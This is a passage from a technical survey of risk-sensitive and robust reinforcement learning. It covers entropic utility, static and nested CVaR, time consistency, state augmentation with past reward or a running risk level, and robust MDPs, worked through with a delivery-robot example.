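$$\rho_\beta(G) = E[G] - \frac{\beta}{2} \mathrm{Var}(G) + \frac{\beta^2}{6} E\big[(G - E[G])^3\big] - \dots$$

For small β, the agent behaves like a mean-variance agent with λ = β/2, and the match is exact for normally distributed returns. The cubic term, which depends on the distribution's skewness (its lopsidedness), lowers the value of a gamble with a long bad tail and raises the value of one with a long good tail.

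At β = 0.001, the robot's short route is worth −1000 × log(0.98e^(−0.01) + 0.02e^(0.2)), or about 5.3, still above the long route's 5. The mean and variance terms alone give 5.4. At β = 0.01, the short route is worth about −3.4, while the same two terms give 1.5. The difference comes from the cubic and higher terms, which are large because of the rare crash. The robot switches to the long route when β reaches about 0.0017.

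| Objective | Short route | Lucky route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Mean minus 0.005 × variance | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Mean minus Gini deviation | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | −3.4 | 3.4 | 5 |
| CVaR at 5% | −74 | 1.6 | 5 |

Neither variance nor Gini deviation distinguishes the lucky route from the short one. The entropic measure does, and because it satisfies monotonicity, adding a reward that is never negative cannot lower the value it assigns. At β = 0.1, which corresponds to λ = 0.05, the even chance of 0 or 100 is worth the same as a certain 6.9.

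The exponential also restores dynamic programming, because it turns a sum into a product. Without discounting, e^(−β(r + G′)) = e^(−βr) × e^(−βG′). If W(x) is the lowest achievable value of E[e^(−βG)] from state x, then

$$W(x) = \min_a\; e^{-\beta r(x,a)} \sum_y q(y \mid x,a)\, W(y)$$

This is the multiplicative Bellman equation behind Howard and Matheson's work. Taking logarithms turns it into an equation for the certainty equivalent V:

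$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_y q(y \mid x,a)\, e^{-\beta V(y)} \Big\}$$

An agent with exponential utility doesn't need to remember its past rewards. If the robot has just crashed, the loss multiplies the exponentials of all its remaining options by the same factor, e^(200β), so their order doesn't change. This property, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion, also makes the agent's plans time-consistent. The drawback is that an agent close to ruin takes the same gambles as one with ample reserves.

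Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hedging*, built a learning algorithm on this equation for traders who need to offset the risk of a portfolio. One neural network chooses the trades and another, the critic, estimates V. The obvious way to train the critic is to minimise the squared error between the two sides of the exponential equation. In practice this was unstable. Very negative value estimates produced enormous exponentials, and the network could reduce most errors simply by raising all its estimates, whatever the rewards. Murray and colleagues replaced the squared error with a loss that depends on the difference between the estimate V and its target y:

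$$E\Big[\frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{-\beta (y - V)} - V\Big]$$

Raising every estimate together no longer helps, and the minimum still satisfies the Bellman equation. They also gave the networks β as an input, so that one pair of networks could learn policies for a range of risk aversion levels.

### Linear-exponential-quadratic control

Control engineers have long used exponential utility for systems with linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and quadratic costs, a combination called linear-exponential-quadratic control. A single step shows how it works. A vehicle is at a distance x from its target and moves by u, and a gust of wind then shifts it by w, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². Its return is −u² − (x + u + w)², so it pays for both effort and error. For 2βσ² < 1, the entropic value is

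$$-u^2 - \frac{(x+u)^2}{1 - 2\beta\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2\beta} \log(1 - 2\beta\sigma^2)$$

This is still quadratic in x and u, so the agent can repeat the calculation over many steps, and its best action is always proportional to its distance from the target. A risk-neutral vehicle chooses u = −x/2 however strong the wind is. With σ² = 1 and β = 0.25, the weight on the error term doubles and the vehicle chooses u = −2x/3. It corrects harder because the wind makes large errors possible. Once 2βσ² reaches 1, the expected exponential is infinite, so every action has a value of minus infinity and the objective can't be used to choose between them.

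### Discounting makes the risk aversion fade

Discounting spoils the neat recursion. If the return is r + γG′, then e^(−βG) = e^(−βr) × e^(−βγG′), and the agent has to evaluate the future with βγ instead of β. A step later the parameter is βγ², and so on:

$$V_\beta(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_y q(y \mid x,a)\, e^{-\beta\gamma V_{\beta\gamma}(y)} \Big\}$$

Suppose the robot makes one trip per step, each with an independent risk of a crash, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01. It does best by taking the long route for the first 18 trips. By then β has shrunk to 0.0015, below the threshold of 0.0017, and the robot takes the short route on every later trip. This is reasonable under discounting, because a crash on the nineteenth trip counts for only 30 instead of 200. But if later crashes injure people just as badly as early ones, the robot starts taking more risk even though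 a crash is no less harmful.

In 1975, Porteus proposed keeping β fixed by replacing V_{βγ} with V_β on the right-hand side. A stationary policy is then optimal, but for a different objective. The entropic value falls as β rises, so keeping β fixed makes the agent more pessimistic about the future than it would be under the original objective.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) turned Porteus's equation into two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state without a model of the environment. The main obstacle is the logarithm, because the logarithm of one sampled outcome is a biased estimate of the logarithm of an average. One version therefore tracks the average inside the logarithm with a separate, faster estimate. The other learns the exponentials directly, since a single sample gives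 an unbiased estimate of them. Thoppe and colleagues proved that both versions converge.

The paper illustrates the objective with an agent that can stay safe for a reward of 0, or take a risk that gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping it forever in a state with a reward of −10 per step. With γ = 0.9, the trap is worth −100. A risk-neutral agent values the risk at 0.92 and the safe action at 0.83, so it takes the risk. An agent with β = 0.11 values the risk at about −47.6, so it stays safe.

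Thoppe and colleagues also stated, in a version from May 2026, that the solution of Porteus's equation equals the discounted exponential utility. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, treat that solution only as a substitute, which can rank stationary policies differently. They report that the two optimal values of E[e^(−βG)] differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected length of an episode. This bound applies when rewards are never negative and every stationary policy eventually ends the episode. Since E[e^(−βG)] then lies between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only for episodes much shorter than 1/(1 − γ) steps. It does not cover tasks with crash penalties.

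The main contribution of Naskar and colleagues is a proof that the error of both algorithms shrinks at about 1/√n after n updates, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the data come from one continuous stream of experience. Halving the error takes about four times as many updates. However, the constants can be enormous. For the example with the trap, with starting estimates of 1, the theorem for the simplest case requires a step size of a/(n + 1) with a above 270 million. This is because the possible values of the exponentials in that example span a factor of several billion.

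Naskar and colleagues also tried the algorithms on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where the agent sometimes slips and a fall carries a penalty of 30. Ordinary Q-learning tended to take the short path beside the cliff. With the risk parameter, βγ, set to 0.0001, the version that learns exponentials behaved much like Q-learning, and with it set to 10, both versions kept away from the edge. These settings are close to the extremes of risk neutrality and worst-case planning. At 10, even a one-in-a-million loss dominates the value once it exceeds about 1.4. The experiment doesn't show how well the algorithms learn at moderate levels of risk aversion.

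### Very large losses

The exponential grows so fast that rare losses can dominate the objective. Suppose a policy returns 0 except for a one-in-a-million chance of −3,000. The mean is −0.003 and CVaR at 5% is −0.06. With β = 0.01, the entropic value is about −1,618. A loss of probability p starts to dominate when its size exceeds log(1/p)/β, which is about 1,382 in this example. Well beyond that size, each extra unit of loss lowers the value by almost a full unit.

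However, an agent that learns from 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of never seeing the loss, in which case it estimates the entropic value as 0.

As with EVaR, heavy-tailed losses make the value minus infinity, whatever the β. Take a loss L that exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for t ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5, its variance is 0.75, and its average over the worst 5% of outcomes is about 4.1. Its expected exponential is

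$$E\big[e^{\beta L}\big] = \int_1^\infty e^{\beta t}\, \frac{3}{t^4}\, dt = \infty$$

because e^(βt) eventually outgrows t⁴, however small β is. Two policies with such losses both have a value of minus infinity, even if one loses ten times as much as the other in every outcome. Capping the losses makes the values finite, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work with bounded rewards throughout. But when the cap is far out in the tail, the value then depends heavily on where the designer put it.

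## Why can a risk-averse plan look wrong once it is under way?

An agent that maximises CVaR may have a reason to abandon a good plan halfway, whereas an agent with exponential utility does not. A task with a single decision is enough to show why.

Suppose an agent maximises CVaR at the 5% level. It has a 5% chance of entering a bad branch and otherwise finishes with a return of 0. In the bad branch, it chooses between a sure return of −60 and a gamble that returns −50 with 90% probability and −100 with 10% probability. Seen from the start, the worst 5% of episodes are the ones that enter the bad branch, so CVaR is the average return there. That average is −60 for the sure loss and 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−100) = −55 for the gamble, so the agent plans to gamble.

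Now suppose the agent enters the branch and recalculates CVaR at 5%. The worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes are all −100, so the gamble is worth −100, while the sure loss is still worth −60. The agent drops its plan to gamble and takes the sure loss, although the plan already allowed for everything it has learned. If it always switches like this, its CVaR from the start is −60 instead of −55.

The missing property is time consistency. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, explain it by comparing two plans that are identical up to some later time. If one plan is sure to look at least as good as the other at that time, it should not look worse now. In the example, the plans differ only in the bad branch. Taking the sure loss looks better once that branch is reached, but worse when judged from the start.

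Both calculations are correct, but they are made at different points in the plan. At the start, the branch is one rare possibility among others, but for an agent already in it, the branch has happened. An insurer pricing a treatment plan in advance may want the calculation made at the start, while a patient who already has the complication may want the one made from within the branch.

### Static and nested risk

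CVaR of the total return is a static risk measure because the agent applies it once, at the start, to the whole episode. The agent applies a nested risk measure at every step, to the current reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. For a risk measure ρ and three rewards, the static value is ρ(r₀ + r₁ + r₂) and the nested value is ρ(r₀ + ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂))), where each inner ρ uses what the agent knows by that step. The two values are equal when ρ is the plain average.

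Andrzej Ruszczyński brought nested risk into MDPs in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, which introduced Markov risk measures. Under such a measure, the risk-adjusted value of the rest of the episode depends only on the current state. The Bellman equation keeps its usual form, with a risk measure in place of the average over next states:

$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,a) + \rho_{\,y \sim q(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[V(y)\big] \Big\}$$

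In the example, the agent first evaluates the bad branch, where the better of −60 and −100 is −60. It then evaluates the start, where the CVaR at 5% of a 5% chance of −60 is also −60. The agent plans to take the sure loss in the bad branch and still chooses it if it reaches that branch.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, set out the theory in terms of costs. Some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time, so the agent doesn't need to remember its past costs. They also cite Ruszczyński's proof that every time-consistent measure must have the nested form if it satisfies three conditions: a stream of zero costs has zero risk, higher costs never lower the risk, and a known present cost is simply added to the risk of the later costs.

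The designer can still choose the measure that applies at each step, such as CVaR, a mixture of CVaRs, or the worst case. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a milder option, the expected worst of N independent draws of the next state. With N = 2, the gamble is worth 0.81 × (−50) + 0.19 × (−100) = −59.5, so the agent narrowly prefers it to the sure loss. This measure is easy to estimate without bias from N sampled next states. However, their upper bound on the agent's total shortfall while it learns contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps. For N = 2 and 20 steps, it is over 500,000.

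### The price of nesting

Nested risk measures can be far more conservative than their risk level suggests. Two nested 5% levels can make the value depend entirely on the worst 5% of the worst 5% of outcomes, which is 0.25% of all outcomes. In the dual form, a second nested step raises the cap on reweighting from a factor of 20 to 400, and ten steps raise it to about ten trillion.

Suppose that the delivery robot makes 100 independent trips on the short route. Static CVaR at 5% is the average return over the worst 5% of these 100-trip episodes. Those worst episodes contain about 5.4 crashes on average, and the static CVaR is about −137. Nested CVaR assigns −74 to every trip, for a total of −7,400, which is the return of an episode with 40 crashes. The static figure describes something an operator could observe in records of past episodes, but the nested figure has no such interpretation.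 Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, prefer static risk because nested risk is too cautious and hard to interpret.

The nested value also depends on when the agent receives information. Suppose a loss of 100 has a probability of 0.25%. If the agent learns the result in one step, CVaR at 5% is −5. Suppose instead that a warning light comes on with a probability of 5% and, if it does, the loss follows with a probability of 5%. The total probability is the same and the agent can do nothing about the warning, but the nested value drops to −100, while the static value is still −5.

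### Why the entropic measure is consistent

For the entropic risk measure with a constant β, the nested and static values are equal. Suppose that the agent will learn some information Y partway through the episode. Its value at that point, ρ_β(G | Y), satisfies

$$e^{-\beta \rho_\beta(G \mid Y)} = E\big[e^{-\beta G} \mid Y\big]$$

To apply the measure again at the start, the agent averages the left-hand side over Y. The average of the conditional averages is the overall average, E[e^(−βG)], so the agent gets the static value of G. In the example, the agent's choice is the same from both viewpoints:

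| β | Gamble, in the branch | Sure loss, in the branch | Gamble, from the start | Sure loss, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −56.3 | −60 | −3.7 | −4.0 |
| 0.1 | −77.6 | −60 | −47.7 | −30.5 |

The agent switches to the sure loss when β reaches about 0.03, wherever it makes the calculation.

Acciaio and Penner (2009) give this argument in *Dynamic risk measures* and show that when β changes over time, the inner average is raised to a power before the agent takes the outer average, so the two no longer combine. Discounting can cause this problem in practice. If the robot that planned to switch to the short route after 18 trips restarts the calculation at that point with its original β, it prefers the long route again and breaks its plan. To stay consistent, it has to carry the reduced β forward.

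Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that the entropic measure is the only one with this combination of properties. Their theorem covers dynamic risk measures, which give the return a cash-invariant value at each point in time, under four conditions:

- **Normalised:** a return of zero has a value of zero.
- **Relevant:** a position that may lose something and can't gain anything has a value below zero.
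- **Time-consistent:** later judgements never overturn earlier ones in the way described above.
- **Law-invariant:** the value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final return.

The mean and the worst case, which count as the two extremes of the entropic family, also meet these conditions. The original theorem assumes an infinite horizon, but *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) proves that two periods are enough.

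Every other risk measure therefore lacks at least one of these properties. Static CVaR is law-invariant but not time-consistent. The warning light example shows that nested CVaR, which is time-consistent, is not law-invariant. Kupper and Schachermayer also prove that if cash invariance is not required, the certainty equivalent of any continuous, strictly increasing utility function is both law-invariant and time-consistent. But an agent with such a utility function generally has to know how much it has already earned.

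Choosing a better fixed rule for the later evaluations doesn't make CVaR time-consistent either. Acciaio and Penner report that, under a mild continuity condition, no time-consistent family of convex risk measures can begin with CVaR. An agent that wants the best static CVaR must instead base its later decisions partly on its past.

### Remembering the reward so far

State augmentation adds this information to the state. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that a single extra number is enough for CVaR. Their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, whose maximum over thresholds η can trade places with the maximum over policies π:

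$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E\big[(\eta - G)^+\big] \Big\}$$

For a fixed threshold, the agent can minimise the expected shortfall by dynamic programming if it keeps track of a number b, the amount that it still needs to collect to reach the threshold. At the start b = η, and each reward r reduces it to b − r. At the end of the episode the shortfall is b if b is positive, and zero otherwise. If W(x, b) is the smallest expected shortfall from state x, then without discounting

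$$W(x,b) = \min_a \sum_y q(y \mid x,a)\, W\big(y,\, b - r(x,a)\big)$$

The agent solves this backwards from the last step, as in any finite-horizon problem, and then searches for the best η. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this undiscounted form and notes that the agent can reach the optimum without choosing actions at random. If all returns lie between −B and B, the agent only needs to search for η in that range.

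For the bad branch, the expression in curly brackets takes these values at three thresholds:

| Threshold η | Gamble | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | −64 | −60 |
| −50 | −55 | −60 |
| 0 | −55 | −60 |

The maximum is −55, so the agent can set η = −50 and plan to gamble. When it enters the branch, b is still −50. The gamble falls short by 50 with 10% probability, or 5 on average, while the sure loss always falls short by 10. The gamble is still the better choice, so the agent no longer changes its plan.

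For a given threshold, the best action depends on what the agent has already earned. If η is −50 and the agent has collected 20 before it enters the branch, then b is −70. The sure loss now keeps the agent above the threshold, while the gamble has an expected shortfall of 3, so the sure loss is better.

The disadvantage of this method is that b is continuous, even when the original task has only a few states. With discounting, the update becomes (b − r)/γ, and b can grow without limit over a long episode. Researchers therefore looked for another number to track.

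### Remembering a running risk level

The alternative, which comes from the dual formula for CVaR, is to track the risk level itself. Suppose that the next state is s with probability p_s. A decomposition due to Pflug and Pichler splits the reweighting of outcomes into two stages:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_\zeta \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_s / p_s}(G \mid s), \quad \sum_s \zeta_s = 1, \quad 0 \le \zeta_s \le \frac{p_s}{\alpha}$$

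The ζ_s are the new probabilities of the states. If a state becomes k times as likely, the risk level within it is also multiplied by k, because the change uses up part of the total reweighting allowed.

In the running example, the worst reweighting raises the probability of the bad branch from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20. The risk level in the branch rises by the same factor, from 5% to 100%, where CVaR is the plain average. The agent should therefore be risk-neutral in the branch and gamble. Its mistake in the original calculation was to keep the risk level at 5% there.

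Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in 2015. It adds the current risk level to the state and computes a value for every combination of state and level. At each step, it minimises over the reweighting and maximises over the actions. The method is attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a fixed grid can cover the range, whereas the reward so far may have no useful bound. Many later papers used the method, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles.

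However, the algorithm does not always find the best policy. Hau and colleagues proved this with a task that begins in state A or state B with equal probability. In state A, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a bet that returns −50 with 40% probability and 100 with 60% probability. State B always gives 10. The agent maximises CVaR at 50%.

The best achievable CVaR is 0, which the agent gets by taking the sure 0. The worst half of the episodes are then those that begin in A, and they all return 0. If the agent takes the bet, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

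Chow's method gives 4. The table below shows the reweighted average for different values of ζ, the new probability of state A. In this task ζ is also the new risk level in A.

| ζ | Bet | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

CVaR requires the agent to fix its policy first and then find the worst ζ for that policy. This gives −14 for the bet and 0 for the sure option, and the larger of these is 0. The algorithm instead finds the best action separately for each ζ and then takes the lowest result. It has swapped the maximum over policies with the minimum over reweightings:

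$$\max_\pi \min_\zeta \;=\; 0 \;<\; 4 \;=\; \min_\zeta \max_\pi$$

The algorithm in effect lets the agent adjust its action to each reweighting, although the agent can't observe the reweighting. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the calculation above is already exact. The error can affect the choice of policy as well as the reported value. The two actions tie at ζ = 0.6, and an implementation that breaks the tie in favour of the bet chooses a policy whose true CVaR is −14 but reports it as 4.

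The decomposition is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy, because there is then no maximum over policies to swap. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier work overlooked the problem. They also found that a similar published decomposition for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy, and they proved a corrected version for that case. VaR's decomposition remains valid when optimizing a policy, because it is a maximum over risk levels, which can be swapped with the maximum over policies. The method that tracks past reward avoids the problem for the same reason.

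Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to how the method evaluates policies that depend on the running risk level. The method can overestimate such a policy's CVaR but never underestimate it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They call the difference between the estimated and true CVaR the CVaR evaluation gap.

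Chow's approach was meant to produce one policy, defined over states and running risk levels, that would be optimal for any starting risk level. Godbout and Durand also proved that no algorithm can always achieve this. They constructed a task in which no such policy exists, because the actions needed for one starting level conflict with those needed for another. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

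The method that tracks past reward doesn't have this limit, because the smallest expected shortfall for a given b doesn't depend on α. The risk level only determines the agent's starting threshold, so a single table of W covers every level.

The running risk level is still useful for explaining a policy. Moghimi and Ku first find a policy by tracking the reward so far, then use the decomposition to calculate the risk levels the policy implies at later states. They do this for spectral measures as well as CVaR.

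### Stock and new Bellman operators

Recent work has returned to past reward and tried to make it more general and easier to learn from. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the extra number "stock" and update it as

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

For CVaR, the initial stock c₀ is −η, so stock is the earlier b with its sign reversed. Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in the units of the present step. With γ = 0.9, a stock of 50 followed by a reward of 0 becomes 55.6, because a later loss must be larger to have the same effect on the discounted total. If G_t is the discounted return from time t on, then c₀ + G₀ = γ^t (c_t + G_t). The agent can therefore control the distribution of its total return by controlling the distribution of c_t + G_t at each step.

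The method of Ávila Pires and colleagues stores a whole return distribution for each pair of state and stock. Learning the distribution isn't enough by itself, because, as Moghimi and Ku point out, choosing the action with the best CVaR at a fixed level at every step optimises neither static nor nested risk. With stock in the state, the method can maximise CVaR and expected utilities, and can also keep a quantity near a target. The objective's ranking of policies must stay the same when all the returns are multiplied by a power of γ. Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep learning agent on these principles. In the Atari game Pong, they could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores by changing its initial stock.

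The classic augmentation has two further problems, which Muni and colleagues address. First, the agent receives no signal until the episode ends, when it learns its shortfall. Second, value iteration can stop at the wrong value function. It starts with a guess at the value function and applies the Bellman equation until the guess stops changing. In an infinite-horizon task with discounting, Bäuerle and Ott's equation contains no reward term, so an initial guess of zero everywhere stays at zero. Muni and colleagues show that zero is the only bounded solution, but the correct solution is unbounded because the expected shortfall grows without limit as the threshold rises.

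Their remedy is to charge the agent for each addition to the shortfall as it happens. With z for the stock, the reward at each step becomes

$$\tilde r(x,z,a) = (-z)^+ - \big(-z - r(x,a)\big)^+$$

Suppose the threshold is −50, so the stock starts at 50, and the agent loses 30, 60 and then 10. Without discounting, the new rewards are 0, −40 and −10. They add up to −50, which is the total return of −100 minus the threshold, but the agent receives the first penalty as soon as it crosses the threshold.

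The resulting value function is bounded by r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The new Bellman operator, the rule that updates the guess, also shrinks the error by a factor of γ each time, from any bounded starting function. The stock can stay within a bounded range too, so the agent can use a grid. Muni and colleagues use these properties to derive versions of value iteration and Q-learning whose error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. Their analysis and experiments assume rewards are never positive, although they say the results can be adapted to rewards that are never negative.

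They also describe two other operators for static risk, both from 2026. Kim and Min's operator learns two functions, a tail value and a tail probability, and works only for finite horizons. Bäuerle and colleagues' operator acts on whole return distributions, but the agent still gets its signal only at the end of the episode.

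## Is aversion to risk the same as preparing for a wrong model?

The calculations for the delivery robot have assumed a crash rate of exactly 2%. If that figure is an estimate from a few hundred trips, it could easily be wrong, which is a reason for caution even if the owner cares only about the average.

A robust MDP models this kind of caution. The designer replaces the single transition law with an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains all the laws that might be true, and the agent maximises its expected return under the worst of them:

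$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E^{\pi,P}[G]$$

Suppose the crash rate is between 0 and 4%. At 4%, the short route returns 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−200) = 1.6 on average, so the robot takes the long route and gets 5. It would do the same for any set of possible crash rates that includes one above about 2.4%.

Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that designers typically estimate a law from data and form a set of every law within a chosen distance of it. The problem then resembles a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an imaginary adversary chooses the most harmful law in the set.

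### Rectangular sets

An ambiguity set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices in other states. Ordinary policies have the same structure, because the action an agent takes in one state doesn't restrict its actions in others. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary therefore faces its own MDP, which standard dynamic programming solves. The adversary's actions are the permitted transition laws, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed.

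Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published robust versions of dynamic programming in 2005. When the adversary can choose separately for each action as well as each state, the robust Bellman equation is

$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}_{x,a}} \sum_y q(y)\, V(y) \Big\}$$

where 𝒫 with the subscript x,a is the set of laws permitted after action a in state x. If the adversary instead has to fix the transitions for all the actions in a state at once, the agent may do better by choosing at random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best stationary policy takes the first action with a probability of √3 − 1, or about 73%.

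The drawback of rectangularity is that the adversary can combine dangers that never occur together. Suppose a storm is moving over the short route, and the chance of a crash is p on the first half and 2% − p on the second, with p unknown. The total chance of a crash is never above 2%, so the worst-case average is 5.8 and the robot takes the short route. A rectangular set lets the adversary put 2% on both halves, which no possible storm does. The total then rises to 3.96%, the worst-case average falls to 1.7, and the robot takes the long route.

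### General sets

More general ambiguity sets avoid this problem but are much harder to handle, partly because the agent may need a memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one action always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It returns to the start after each visit. With γ = 0.9, an agent that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random, which is worth about 2.4, while an agent that remembers the result of its first choice gets about 4.3. The ambiguity set in this example is rectangular, because only one state has uncertain transitions, but it contains just two models. If the designer adds all the mixtures of the two, memory stops helping, because under the even mixture both actions reach the good state half the time. Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann and co-authors with the general proof, from 2013, that robust problems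 can require history-dependent policies.

The other difficulty is computation. Even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible. The probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. With n towns, this rule limits the average time between visits home to n steps. The adversary can make the agent take exactly n steps to return every time only if the network has such a round trip, so a method for computing the worst-case return would also solve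 the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

### The duality between risk and robustness

The dual formulas for risk measures lead to the same kind of problem. With finitely many outcomes, a coherent measure is the lowest expected return over some compact, convex set 𝒬 of distributions, while the entropic measure adds a penalty for moving away from the model's own distribution q:

$$\rho(G) = \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{Q}} E_\xi[G], \qquad \rho_\beta(G) = \min_\xi \Big\{ E_\xi[G] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\xi \,\|\, q) \Big\}$$

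For CVaR at 5%, the adversary does best by reweighting the outcomes so that the crash probability rises from 2% to 40%, which gives a value of −74. A risk-averse robot that is sure the crash rate is 2% therefore values the short route exactly as a risk-neutral robot would if it knew only that the rate was at most 40%. Under the entropic measure with β = 0.01, the adversary raises the crash probability to 14%, which lowers the average to −20. The penalty then adds back 16.6, giving the earlier value of −3.4.

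### A budget for the episode or for each step

The set 𝒬 contains distributions over whole episodes, while a robust MDP needs transition laws. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, made the connection for static CVaR. They worked with costs, but the result carries over to returns. Let δ_t be the factor by which the adversary changes the probability of the transition at step t. The static CVaR of a policy is its lowest expected return when the adversary must respect

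$$\delta_1 \times \delta_2 \times \dots \times \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

in every possible episode. The adversary thus has one budget for the whole episode and can't make the worst happen at every step. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the states before and after the step, but Grand-Clément's version lets it depend on the whole history, which the equality needs in general. The result concerns a fixed policy, so it survives the error that Hau and colleagues later found in the planning algorithm from the same paper.

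Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new budget of 1/α at every step. This is why, over the robot's 100 trips, the worst case at the 5% level was about 5.4 crashes under static CVaR but 40 under nested CVaR. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami (2012) with showing that nested coherent risk is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular set.

| Objective | Limit on the adversary | Separate at each step? |
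|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | Factors multiply to at most 1/α over the episode | No |
| Nested CVaR | Each factor is at most 1/α | Yes |
| Static EVaR | Expected KL divergence adds up to at most log(1/α) over the episode | No |
| Entropic | No limit, but a penalty of KL/β | Yes |

The table also shows why some objectives allow simple dynamic programming. The entropic measure does because the KL divergence of a whole episode is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the adversary's penalty can be calculated step by step. Under static CVaR and EVaR, the adversary's options depend on how much of its budget it has already used, which prevents simple dynamic programming.

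For nested risk, *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* notes that earlier work on general Markov risk measures had proved the equivalence only for a modified robust problem in which the ambiguity set changes with the agent's policy.

For example, an agent that picks between actions at random faces a mixture of their next states, and changing the action probabilities changes the mixture the adversary can reweight. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) aims for a broader equivalence.

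### Where the equivalence stops

Two agents can assign the same value to a route and still respond differently to new evidence. Suppose 100,000 trips confirm the crash rate of 2%. The designer can then shrink the ambiguity set to a narrow range around 2%, and the robust robot goes back to the short route. The robot that maximises CVaR at 5% stays on the long one, because its objective penalises the crashes themselves. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes the usual robust objective as averse to uncertainty about the model but neutral towards chance. He considers this objective a natural choice for tasks that the agent repeats so often that good and bad runs average out.

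Reweighting also can't introduce an event that has zero probability in the model. Godbout and Durand point out that CVaR's adversary multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. EVaR and the entropic measure have the same limit. If the robot has made 50 trips without a crash and uses that record as its model, its CVaR on the short route is 10 at every risk level. A robust designer could instead reason that 50 safe trips would have a probability below 5% if the crash rate were above 5.8%. With an ambiguity set of crash rates from 0 to 5.8%, the short route's worst average is −2.2, and the robot takes the long route.

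Wasserstein sets can include new events too. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the model always keeps the robot in the middle of the path, where its reward is 10. In a ditch 3 metres away, its reward would be −200. A Wasserstein radius of 0.12 metres lets the adversary move 4% of the probability into the ditch, which lowers the average reward to 1.6. The designer still has to know about the ditch and assign it a reward.

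Risk aversion can also help with errors that the duality doesn't cover. Chow and colleagues had a simulated vehicle plan a path across a grid with 80 obstacles, where 5% of its moves went in a random direction. They then tested it on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved by one cell. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, while a policy trained for CVaR at 11% failed in 5. On successful runs, the cautious policy's cost was only about 4% higher. The duality doesn't guarantee this protection, because the original map gave no chance of a collision in a cell without an obstacle. The cautious policy probably did better because the room it left for random moves also allowed for obstacles that had shifted.

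### Training against an adversary

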